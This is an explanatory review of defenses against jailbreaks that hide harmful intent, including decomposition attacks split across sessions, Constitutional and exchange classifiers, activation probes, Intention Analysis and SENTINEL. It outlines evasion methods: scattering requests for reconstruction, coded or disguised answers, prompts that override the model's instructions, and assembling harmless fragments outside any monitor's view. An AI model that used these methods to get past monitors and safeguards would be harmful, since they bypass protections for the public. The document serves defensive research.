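# The intent-in-context assumption behind conversation-level jailbreak defenses

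## What must a jailbreak defense see to recognise harmful intent?

Companies train chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a nerve agent or breaking into a company's network. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around such safeguards and obtains the harmful help. Many defenses against jailbreaks check the conversation for a harmful goal. This can work only if the conversation states the goal or contains enough evidence to infer it, and a person who wants harmful help doesn't have to reveal that much.

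The model can learn about the person it is helping only from its context, which is all the text it can read when it makes one decision. The context usually holds standing instructions from the company that runs the service, the conversation so far and any documents the user has attached. For an agent (a model that works in a loop, calling tools such as a web browser and reading what they return), it also holds the results of earlier steps. A session is one such conversation or agent run. Separate sessions are separate contexts unless something links them, such as a memory feature that copies notes between chats. Users need no skill to move from one context to another. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) list everyday ways this happens, such as switching threads, starting a fresh chat or moving to another interface.

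Two kinds of safeguard act on this text. Refusal training changes the model itself so that it tends to decline harmful requests, which means the same network determines whether to answer and generates the answer. An external classifier is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that scores the text for harm and blocks it when the score passes a threshold. The developer can retrain the classifier or move the threshold without changing the main model.

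Companies run both. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the safeguards for Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities. They include trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection, which looks for misuse outside the live exchange. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large gain on requests for disallowed help, but it doesn't show how either model handles a request that looks like ordinary work.

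### The intent-in-context assumption

The intent-in-context assumption is that the context a defense reads contains the harmful goal, or enough fragments to infer it. A fragment is one request or answer that serves a harmful goal but looks ordinary by itself. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) attribute a narrow version to standard defenses, which rely on a harmful request appearing within a single context window (the stretch of text a model can read at once). Liao and colleagues find a wider version in newer defenses that accumulate evidence over many turns. These defenses typically need the relevant history to stay visible to the monitor.

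Brown and colleagues illustrate this difficulty with the example of fraudsters trying to win a remote job under a false identity. They ask the model for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do every day, and no request needs to mention the false identity. Only the fraudsters know what the pieces are for and how they fit together.

OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme* (2025) describes dozens of banned accounts whose activity resembled publicly reported schemes linked to North Korea, though OpenAI could not determine where the operators were. The operators generated résumés and cover letters for fictitious applicants, often tailored to a particular job listing. They also invented people to supply references and wrote posts to recruit real people who would host laptops or lend their identities. Once an applicant appeared to have the job, they used the models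 to do the work and to explain why the new colleague avoided video calls or logged in from an unauthorised country. The cover letters and interview answers look innocent on their own, but a careful reader might well be suspicious of the requests for cover stories. The case is therefore better evidence that misuse spreads over many accounts than that every fragment looks innocent.

The assumption also has an exact form. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, supply most of the notation. Write τ, the trace, for the record of messages among the user, the model and its tools. A monitor has a view V, the part of τ that it can read, and a scoring function f, and it raises a flag when f(V) reaches a threshold θ. Pramod and colleagues define τ for a single agent run, but τ can just as well stand for all the traffic a company handles, with V as whatever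 part of it a defense reads. For a harmful goal h, the assumption is then:

> whenever the traffic τ serves h, the view V points to h,

where "points to" means that the content of V, taken together, makes h likely enough to act on. Bayes' rule gives the condition for that:

> odds of h after reading V = odds of h beforehand × P(V | h) / P(V | not h).

The fraction on the right is the rate at which people with the harmful goal produce such text, divided by the rate for everyone else. Suppose one in 10,000 requests for a cover letter serves a fraud, and fraudsters use the same words as honest applicants. The fraction is then 1, so the estimated chance of fraud should stay at one in 10,000 after the request is read, however good the classifier is. If the user also asks for an excuse for never appearing on camera, and fraudsters ask for that 50 times as often as other people, the chance rises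 to about one in 200. That might justify a closer look but would hardly justify a ban.

A defense that infers intent needs the attacker's requests to reveal the goal. Pramod and colleagues define a decomposition attack as a series of sub-requests that together suffice to accomplish a harmful goal h, while no single one does. An attack can meet this definition without revealing h. For example, a cover letter and a set of interview answers would greatly help someone get a job under a false name, but they would be just as useful to an applicant using their real name.

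### Where the fragments and the plan sit

Whether the assumption holds depends on where the attacker keeps things. Three arrangements recur in the research on jailbreaks.

| Case | Where the fragments sit | Where the assembly happens | Where the plan is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction attack | One context | In that context, by the model, on the user's instruction | In that context, in disguise |
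| Subtasks in sequence | One context, over several turns | In that context, or afterwards by the user | Perhaps unstated, but all the fragments are there to infer it from |
| Subtasks over several contexts | Several contexts | Outside all of them, by a person or another model | Outside all of them |

In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a harmful request through a longer, innocuous text and tells the model to put it back together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report such attacks on an earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers. Their defense is an exchange classifier, which judges a model's output together with the input that prompted it. For the attack to work, the model must be able to reconstruct the request from the text it has, so a sufficiently able monitor with the same text could reconstruct it too.

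When a user requests subtasks one after another in the same conversation, the sequence can reveal a harmful goal that the user never states. A fraudster might use one long chat to write a résumé for an invented engineer, then a reference from an invented former manager, then answers for the engineer's interview. A monitor that reads the whole conversation can detect that the same user requested both the résumé and the reference.

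If the fraudster spreads the same requests over fresh chats, that juxtaposition no longer appears in any context. The answers come together only on the fraudster's own computer, a step called external assembly. Brown and colleagues (2025) model an attacker who uses a strong model with safeguards to answer the harmless-looking subtasks and a weak local model without safeguards to merge the answers. Liao and colleagues allow the assembler to be a person or another model. They offer the harmless analogy of a robotics project split into questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. None of these questions paraphrases another, and someone who saw only one of them would have no particular reason to think of a robot.

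Papers use "decomposition" both for attacks whose subtasks share one context and for attacks whose subtasks are spread over several, so readers can't tell from the term alone which kind a defense was tested on. In the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, the sub-requests of an attack all occur in one trace, which the monitor can be given in full. Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, use the term for subtasks that need not share a conversation or retain any history of one another. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, distinguish the two kinds of attack and test both against one monitor with a fixed prompt. It caught essentially all the attacks whose subtasks shared a context, but only about 20% of those whose subtasks ran in separate contexts. A good result against "decomposition attacks" may therefore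 apply only to attacks within a single context, which are easier to catch.

### How wide a view can be

Defenses differ in how much of the traffic they read at once. The possible views run from very narrow to wider than any one company can manage alone:

- One message. The defense reads a single request or a single answer. In the job fraud it has a cover letter.
- One exchange. It reads an answer together with the input that led to it, which helps when either is obscure without the other.
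- One conversation or agent run. It reads everything since the session began, as a trace monitor does: a separate model that follows the running record and can flag it.
- One account. It also draws on the user's other sessions, so a résumé from Monday and a reference from Thursday can meet.
- One provider. It compares traffic from different accounts at the same company, which matters for a ring that holds dozens of them.
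- Several providers. It would combine evidence from companies that each hold part of the traffic.

Kothamasu and colleagues tested three guard models (ready-made safety classifiers) on single messages without context. They had a language model split 253 harmful agent tasks into about six subtasks each, then gave the guards these subtasks without the parent task or the neighbouring subtasks. The guards labelled between 96.5% and 97.3% of the subtasks benign. The researchers had designed the subtasks to look benign, so the result confirms that the design worked but doesn't estimate how much real misuse would pass. Still, it shows how little of a harmful task a single message has to contain.

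Companies already look beyond a single conversation in some cases. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that a message can seem harmless while a pattern within a long conversation, or across conversations, suggests something worse, and its human reviewers consider a flagged user's behaviour over time. For Astra, OpenAI reports work on context that crosses conversations and wider monitoring of users it rates as high risk. Companies share less with each other. After the job fraud, OpenAI passed its insights to industry peers and the authorities, but this falls well short of letting one company see another's traffic live. Kothamasu and colleagues point out that an attacker may use different accounts or different models for different subtasks.

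*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides useful terms for what these views can miss. A stateless defense judges only the current request, while a stateful defense keeps evidence from earlier contexts and uses it in later decisions. To use that evidence, a stateful defense must group requests by signals such as accounts, timing and routing. The paper calls the groups it can form linkable groups, and the party that ends up with the answers an access coalition. A fraud ring with forty accounts could be one coalition spread across forty linkable groups, and a shared office account could be one linkable group containing several unrelated coalitions. The service observes linkable groups, but the harm depends on coalitions. Sun and colleagues prove that when the two differ, the intent-in-context assumption can fail however well the defense interprets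 what it reads.

### Measuring a detector

The false-positive rate, one of the two numbers used to report almost every result about these defenses, is the share of harmless cases that a defense wrongly flags. Even when this rate is low, most flags can be wrong because misuse is rare. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful, and a detector catches 90 of the 100. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it also flags 9,999 harmless conversations, so fewer than 1% of its flags are correct. If the rate is 0.05% and the detector still catches 90, it wrongly flags about 500 conversations, and roughly 15% of its flags are correct.

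Researchers set very different limits on how much harmless traffic a defense may flag. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic report that their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, while its predecessor refused 0.38%. (A flag rate includes correct flags, but misuse is so rare that it is close to a false-positive rate.) Sun and colleagues let a defense block at most 1% of harmless requests that seek the same capabilities as an attack, and at most 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Pramod and colleagues compare monitors at a limit of 10% of harmless traces, 200 times Anthropic's flag rate. Their harmless traces are benchmark controls rather than a sample of everyday use, so the two percentages do not measure quite the same thing. Even so, a monitor's catch rate at a 10% limit is little help in judging whether a company could use it for all its customers.

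AUC measures how well a detector ranks cases, regardless of threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two harmful conversations score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the harmful conversation scores higher in five of the six possible harmful-harmless pairs, and the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. But a threshold that flags none of the harmless conversations must be above 0.7, where the detector catches only one of the two harmful ones. A detector with a respectable AUC can therefore have a poor catch rate at the strict thresholds a busy service needs.

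In the 2025 study by Brown and colleagues, Llama-Guard-3-8B, an openly available safety classifier, read one prompt at a time and reached an AUC of 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on subtasks from decomposed questions. An AUC of 0.60 means that about 60% of the time, the classifier gave a higher score to a subtask from a question that leading models refuse than to one from a question they answer, where chance would give 50%. The comparison was demanding because the "safe" subtasks came from a test of hazardous knowledge and not from everyday chat. But subtasks that serve a harmful goal most resemble this kind of legitimate technical question, so a defense has to be able to tell the two apart.

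## How do classifiers detect a harmful request broken up inside one conversation?

Reconstruction attacks keep all the evidence of a harmful request in one conversation, yet they got past the classifiers Anthropic published in January 2025. This was partly because one classifier checked only the user's text and another checked only the model's, so neither could detect harm that was apparent only from the two together.

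### Separate classifiers for prompts and answers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that work on nearly all the harmful questions in a field. They focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A novice trying to make such a weapon would need detailed, correct answers to many questions in a row, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is much less dangerous than a universal one.

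The "constitution" is a set of plain-language rules about what the model may help with. For example, the model may explain high-school chemistry but may not help purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes example questions and answers, both allowed and forbidden. The researchers then make more examples by translating these, rewording them and putting them inside known jailbreaks. To cover a new danger, they can add a rule and generate more training data.

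Anthropic trained two classifiers on this material. The input classifier scores the user's prompt. After each token (a word or part of a word) of the answer, the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

The output classifier does not receive the prompt, so if a user and a model agree on a code, it may not be able to interpret the answer. The designers knew this and trained the input classifier to block prompts that try to set up coded communication. This solves the problem only if the input classifier detects every such attempt.

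Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype to find its weaknesses, and about 183 took an active part. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody submitted a jailbreak that got answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, too much for practical use. A retuned version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and blocked about 95% of a set of automated attacks. Anthropic later acknowledged that its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find, had turned up one universal jailbreak.

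### What the two classifiers missed

Cunningham and colleagues found two weaknesses when they tested this design further. The first was the reconstruction attack, in which an attacker might hide the pieces of a request in a long stretch of harmless computer code and leave the model to extract and answer it. The input classifier receives all the pieces but must produce a score without writing anything down, whereas the guarded model can reassemble the request as it writes.

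Attackers exploited the other weakness by telling the model to disguise its answers, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings" or by speaking in riddles. An output classifier can recognize some disguises, such as a standard text encoding, without seeing the prompt. But it is likely to miss harmful content when the prompt contains the key to decoding it.

In the previous section's notation, the input classifier's view V was the prompt and the output classifier's view was the answer. The prompt or the answer alone may be nearly as common in harmless traffic as in harmful traffic, which keeps P(V | h) / P(V | not h) close to 1. The two together can still be very rare in harmless traffic. The context therefore contained the evidence, as the intent-in-context assumption requires, but neither classifier received enough of it.

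Government testers had already found weaknesses of this kind. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute had access to early versions of the classifiers. Their testers split harmful strings into harmless-looking pieces within a wider context. They also built a universal jailbreak that encoded the harmful exchange, and Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of patching that one exploit.

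These attacks also make the model's answers less accurate, because decoding and encoding leave it less capacity for the problem itself. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack that combined scattered requests with disguised answers, and to 49% under another. Since the questions offer four choices, guessing would score about 25%, so the first attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half. Either loss would seriously handicap an attacker who needs reliable chemistry, but the gap between the two suggests that someone could design an attack that reduces accuracy even less.

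### Scoring the answer beside the prompt

The exchange classifier replaces the split view with a joint one. Write x for the prompt, together with any earlier conversation, and y₁, y₂, … for the tokens of the answer. The defense then works as follows:

1. Before the model answers, the classifier scores x alone, as the old input classifier did, and can block the request at once.
2. As the model writes, the classifier reads the new tokens in batches. After each batch it computes a fresh score, f(x, y₁…yₜ), for the prompt and the answer so far.
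3. If any score reaches the threshold θ, the system stops the answer there.

The repeated scoring matters most for reconstruction attacks. At the first step, the classifier has only scattered pieces of the request and perhaps an odd instruction. Once the model begins to respond, it often writes the pieces out in order, which gives the classifier stronger evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found that the result tends to look like the ciphers the input classifier had already learned to block. If the attacker asks for a disguised answer, the classifier also has the prompt that explains the disguise.

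The classifier can store its computations on the prompt and process only the new tokens, so it doesn't have to reprocess the same text for every score. It also needed no special training. The researchers took their input classifier and kept running it after the model had started to answer.

### The red-team comparison

Cunningham and colleagues compared the two designs by paying people to break them. Participants tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the bounty rose with the number answered. A language model graded each answer against a rubric, a checklist of details drawn from what an unguarded model would provide. An answer counted if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score. The researchers called an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

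Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older design. Four were universal, meaning they worked on all eight questions, and the participants who found them reported spending an average of 27 hours. Testing the exchange classifier turned up 2 high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. Only one was universal, and it took 100 hours to find. The number of high-risk vulnerabilities per query fell by slightly more than half.

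Luck could explain much of this difference because so few high-risk vulnerabilities were found. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four. If such discoveries happen independently, a system that was no better would still show two or fewer about one time in five. The discovery times also suggest that the newer system is better, but the 100-hour figure comes from a single person's report.

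Besides what the classifier could see, the comparison also changed the model being guarded and the size of the classifier. The older classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues think this made little difference, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier's strength. The change in classifier size is a bigger problem. In the older system, a model smaller than Claude Haiku 3.5 checked the answers, whereas the exchange classifier was a fine-tuned Haiku 3.5. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having a larger model read the answers, and the experiment can't separate that from the benefit of reading them beside the prompt. The larger model also made the new defense about 50% more expensive to run.

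### Making the classifier cheap enough

Almost all traffic is harmless, so running the best classifier on every exchange wastes most of the computation. Cunningham and colleagues used a cascade, in which a classifier that takes little compute screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a better classifier. Because the first classifier never refuses a request itself, it can have a high false-alarm rate.

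In their first cascade, the screening model used about a third as much compute as the full classifier and escalated roughly 10% of traffic. The average exchange therefore took 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the full classifier on everything. Newer models and faster software reduced this further, and the whole system used less than a fifth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. In any cascade, the better classifier never sees an attack that the screening model lets through, so the researchers set the screening threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their own red-teaming.

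Screening still accounted for about 77% of the cost, so they replaced the screening model with a linear probe. While a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. The probe reuses these numbers, which the guarded model has to compute anyway. If ψₜ stands for the activations from all layers at token t, the probe computes:

> zₜ = W·ψₜ + b, and pₜ = σ(zₜ).

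Training sets the weights W and the constant b. The raw score zₜ, called a logit, can be any number, and the function σ converts it into a probability pₜ that the exchange is harmful. For Gemma 3 27B, an openly available model, such a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier built on the much smaller Gemma 3 4B.

A probe that reacted to single tokens would raise many false alarms, since one odd word can produce a high score. During training, the researchers therefore average the logit over the latest 16 tokens:

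> z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16.

Suppose 15 tokens score −4 and one scores +8. The +8 alone would give a probability above 0.999, but the average score is −3.25, which gives a probability of about 0.04, so the probe doesn't trigger. A passage that scores high throughout still has a high average. In live use, the system uses a running average, which serves the same purpose with less memory.

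Training has to deal with a further difficulty, one that resembles the problem of fragments. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe must give a score at every token. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the shared paragraph. To prevent this, the researchers weight each token's contribution to the training error by

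> wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ),

where the sum runs over all the scored tokens and the constant τ, set to 1, controls how sharply the weight concentrates on high scores. Tokens that the probe already considers harmless then count for almost nothing, so it can score the opening as harmless and change its verdict when the harmful part arrives. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange carries a heavy penalty, as it should when one alarm can cut off a whole answer.

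A probe should help against reconstruction attacks in particular, because the guarded model must work out the hidden request to answer it, and its activations may show this even when the text doesn't. Anthropic also argues that attackers find it harder to manipulate a model's internal states than its final output. On a set of about 7,000 stored red-team exchanges, the probe missed roughly 1.4% of attacks at a threshold that refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 performed similarly. But the attacks were fixed in advance, so nobody could adapt them to the probe. The researchers also cut every exchange to at most 20,000 tokens, so the result is weak evidence of how well the probe detects fragments scattered across a very long conversation.

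The probe and the separate classifier also tended to make different mistakes, which makes them more useful together. In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of them. A classifier built on Haiku 4.5 then scores the escalated exchanges, and the system combines the two logits, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45.

| System | Model guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities / queries | Rate per million queries | Cost (older design = 100) | Production traffic refused |
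|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Sonnet 3.7 | 13 / 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 2 / 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Opus 4 | 5 / 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | Sonnet 4.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system clearly saves computation. Anthropic reports that it adds about 1% to the computation needed to serve Claude Opus 4. Its 0.05% flag rate comes from a month of real Sonnet 4.5 traffic, which it scored in a shadow deployment alongside the live service. The published comparison with a 0.38% refusal rate overstates the improvement, because that rate comes from the January 2025 system. Anthropic's newer implementation of the same two-classifier design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems had lower refusal rates than the final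 one.

The robustness ranking is less certain. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. A second such vulnerability would have put the system's rate above that of the plain exchange classifier. Before testing the two later systems, Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top bounty to $35,000 and gave participants practice questions with their rubrics, so the rates in the table don't come from one controlled experiment.

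The results also depend on who is attacking. Bounty participants found no jailbreak that worked against the two-stage cascade on all eight questions, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the bounty did find universal ones, with substantial effort and automated tools. UK AISI, the British institute that had tested the early classifiers, has since developed an automated attack that it believes is the first to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers. The only feedback the attack needs is whether the system has blocked an input. A bounty that ends without a universal jailbreak shows that finding one is hard for the people who took part, but better-equipped attackers may still succeed.

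### From weapons questions to hacking

In June 2026 Anthropic applied the same design to hacking. It released one powerful model as Mythos 5, for a small group of trusted partners, and as Fable 5, for the public, with extra classifiers. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, a probe screens all of Fable 5's traffic for harmful cyber use, and a trained classifier examines what the probe flags. When the system blocks a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead.

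On ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to turn known software flaws into working attacks, these safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after 27 turns on average. This shows that the classifiers can detect this kind of work when nobody disguises it, but that even then it can take them many turns.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way to disguise prompts so that Fable 5 would identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an exploit. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) plays down the danger, arguing that weaker models could produce the same results. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding and debugging. As of the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

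The extra false alarms occur because an exchange alone can't always show whether a request is legitimate. A security consultant testing a client's network and a criminal breaking into it may ask for the same things and receive the same answers. In describing what its cyber classifiers should block, Anthropic says the difference lies in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. Since the classifier can't verify either, Fable 5 blocks high-risk requests of this sort from everyone, along with a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. In September, Anthropic widened this margin for the more capable Fable 5.1, although it also reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. It had found no evidence of a "critical" jailbreak, the highest of its five severity levels, though this doesn't rule out less severe ones.

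All of these tests count an attack as successful only if the guarded model itself provides something harmful. Anthropic took the same position in June, when a well-known jailbreaker claimed to have broken Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply that a real jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with a high-risk activity, and that the Fable 5 outputs shown contained only general information from public sources. This standard is reasonable for judging a classifier, but it would not count an attack in which a person collects ordinary answers from several conversations and combines them elsewhere. Some participants in the 2025 red-teaming did split harmful tasks into innocuous parts, but the graders still checked each submitted answer against the rubric for a harmful question. Someone who asks plain, harmless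 questions also avoids the drop in accuracy that Opus 4 showed on GPQA, because the model has nothing to decode.

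## What can a model infer when it is asked to analyse the user's intent?

In intent analysis, a language model first states what the user is trying to achieve, then answers with that statement in its context. Researchers developed it to counter jailbreaks that hide a harmful question in a role-play or a long piece of fiction. A model playing a character may answer the question as part of the scene, even if it would refuse the same question asked plainly.

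### Stating the intention before answering

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Intention Analysis Makes LLMs A Good Jailbreak Defender*, turned this idea into a pair of prompts. Write x for the user's message, M for the model, and I₁ and I₂ for two fixed instructions:

> a = M(I₁, x), then y = M(I₁, x, a, I₂).

The first instruction tells the model to state the "essential intention" of the message, with attention to safety, ethics and legality, but not to answer yet. The second tells it to answer the message using the intention it stated, a, while following its safety rules. The model needs no extra training. Because a depends only on x, it can help the model use the evidence in the message but can't add any.

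The researchers tested Intention Analysis on eight models, all from 2024 or earlier. The attacks included hand-written prompts from online communities (a set called DAN), nested fiction, and prompts optimised by software. To measure helpfulness, they used AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to ordinary questions with those of an older model.

| Model | Average attack success, without → with (%) | AlpacaEval win rate, without → with (%) |
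|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM-6B | 72.5 → 2.9 | 28.7 → 25.3 |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 23.5 → 0.03 | 57.5 → 57.6 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 13.8 → 0.06 | 78.8 → 69.6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 79.0 → 2.9 | 66.2 → 63.8 |
| Vicuna-13B | 82.1 → 1.1 | 71.4 → 73.5 |
| MPT-30B-Chat | 70.0 → 8.3 | 72.1 → 70.7 |
| DeepSeek-67B-Chat | 60.0 → 3.7 | 86.4 → 78.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.0 → 0.2 | 80.3 → 76.6 |

Attack success fell by 48 percentage points on average. Zhang and colleagues say the method doesn't significantly compromise helpfulness. That is fair for most of the models but overstated for Llama 3 and DeepSeek, whose win rates dropped by 9 and 8 points. Running two stages also roughly doubles the response time.

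The scoring probably overstates how well the defense works. On every attack set in the table except DAN, a reply counted as safe if it contained a phrase from a list that included "I'm sorry" and "illegal". A reply that warned the user that something was illegal and then explained how to do it would count as safe. But GPT-3.5 graded the DAN replies for actual harm, and Vicuna-7B's share of harmful replies still fell from 48% to 3%, so the word list doesn't explain all of the improvement.

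It's less clear that the improvement comes from inferring intent. When Zhang and colleagues let one model analyse the message and another answer it, the choice of analyst hardly mattered. Vicuna-13B gave harmful replies to 54.7% of DAN prompts with no analysis, 1.25% when the smaller Vicuna-7B did the analysis and 0.64% when it did its own. They concluded that the small model analyses intent well enough. But when they replaced the stated intentions with a placeholder or random words, attack success on DAN stayed below 10%, even when every intention was wrong. Much of the protection must therefore come from the format, perhaps the extra turn and the reminder about safety rules.

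The study reports that most models recognised over 90% of hidden intentions, but it counted any analysis that opened with the required phrase as recognition. In one published example, the user wants to evict a neighbourhood's residents "by any means necessary". ChatGLM-6B described the intention as demolishing the neighbourhood while ensuring the residents' safety and well-being. This description was badly wrong, but the model still refused the request. MPT-30B-Chat scored nearly 100% on recognition but still gave harmful replies to about 19% of one set of prompts.

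### Matching the prompt with the answer

*Reactivating Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the answer to infer the user's intent instead of asking the model to describe it. Its method, SENTINEL, relies on the fact that harmful answers tend to be about what the attacker really wanted, however elaborate the prompt. If someone disguises a request for bomb-making instructions as a request for a poem, a successful answer will still be about making a bomb. The parts of the prompt that resemble the answer are therefore likely to be the real request, and the rest is likely to be disguise.

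SENTINEL finds those parts while the model is writing:

1. It divides the prompt and the answer so far into overlapping windows of 5, 10 and 15 tokens, and averages the model's activations over each window.
2. It gives every prompt window a weight in p and every answer window a weight in q, choosing the weights to make the expression below as small as possible.
3. It deletes the tokens with low weights. It does this at five levels of strictness and keeps the two shortened texts that differ most.
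4. It feeds these back to the model and measures how far the activations point along the "refusal direction", which is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. If the score is too high, it stops the answer and adds a refusal.

The expression in step 2 is

> pᵀDₓᵧq − α(pᵀDₓₓp + qᵀDᵧᵧq),

where Dₓᵧ lists the squared distances between prompt windows and answer windows, and Dₓₓ and Dᵧᵧ list the distances within the prompt and within the answer. The weights in p add up to 1, as do those in q. The first term is small when the heavily weighted parts of the prompt and answer resemble each other. The bracket rewards weights that cover windows with different content, so that the method doesn't settle on a single matching phrase. The researchers set α to 0.25.

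Suppose a prompt has one window of story and one with the real request, and the answer has one window. The story is 1.5 from the answer, the request is 0.3 from it, and the two prompt windows are 1.2 apart. Splitting the weight equally between the prompt windows gives 0.9 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75. Putting it all on the request gives 0.3, so SENTINEL discards the story.

The method doesn't change the model's weights, but whoever runs it needs access to the activations. In the experiments, it checked the answer every 10 tokens, up to ten times, so it covered only about the first hundred tokens. It could miss an answer that turned harmful after that.

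Chen and colleagues compared SENTINEL with the two-stage version of Intention Analysis on two openly available models. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B: Intention Analysis | Llama 3.1 8B: SENTINEL | Qwen 2.5 14B: Intention Analysis | Qwen 2.5 14B: SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (adds an optimised string of characters) | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
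| FewShot (simple rewriting) | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| PAIR (a second model keeps rewriting the request) | 5.0 | 3.7 | 9.7 | 5.0 |
| RADICAL (mixes in harmless requests) | 10.3 | 6.3 | 13.3 | 8.7 |
| AutoDAN (long, automatically generated prompts) | 9.3 | 0.3 | 12.0 | 0.3 |
| GPTFuzz (long prompts made by altering templates) | 8.7 | 0.7 | 13.0 | 0.7 |

Intention Analysis did slightly better on GCG and FewShot, by a handful of cases, and much worse on the long prompts. These prompts often tell the model to disregard its earlier instructions, which include the request to analyse intent. In one example, the model correctly stated the harmful intention in the first stage, then immediately wrote the harmful text, and refused only in the second stage. A service could avoid this leak by showing users only the second stage. SENTINEL gives the model no instruction for a prompt to override, which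 probably explains much of its advantage on the long prompts.

The researchers also attacked SENTINEL with full access to Vicuna-7B's internals, trying to make it give the real request a low weight. When they lowered the weight, the answers often became irrelevant or turned into gibberish. When they forced the answers to stay on topic, the match between the answers and the request exposed the request again. At most 6.7% of these attacks worked, but the defense's designers ran the test themselves, on a single small model.

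SENTINEL's false positives are harder to dismiss. Across four models, it raised the refusal rate for ordinary questions from under 1% to between 1.6% and 3.1%. With SENTINEL, the models refused between 21% and 34% of the questions in OR-Bench, which are harmless but close to the boundary with harmful ones. Most competing defenses in the study led to more refusals, but Mistral 7B refused only 1.7% of these questions with no defense.

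### Misread intent and absent intent

Both methods can misread intent that is present in the text, because a disguise or a stray instruction misleads the analysis. Better training can reduce this kind of error, as Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) show in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*. They gave a stronger model the disguised and plain versions of 100 harmful requests. For each request, the model wrote out the reasoning that leads from the disguise to the real request, followed by a safe reply. They then trained smaller models to produce this reasoning from the disguised version alone, and mixed in several times as many harmless examples.

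Under the PAIR attack, Qwen 2.5 7B gave harmful answers 99% of the time with no defense, 89% with Intention Analysis and 22% after this training. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figures were 98%, 60% and 40%. The true rates are higher, because Yeo and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if a grading model gave it the maximum harm score of 10. The trained GPT-4.1-mini still had an average harm score of 6.5 under PAIR.

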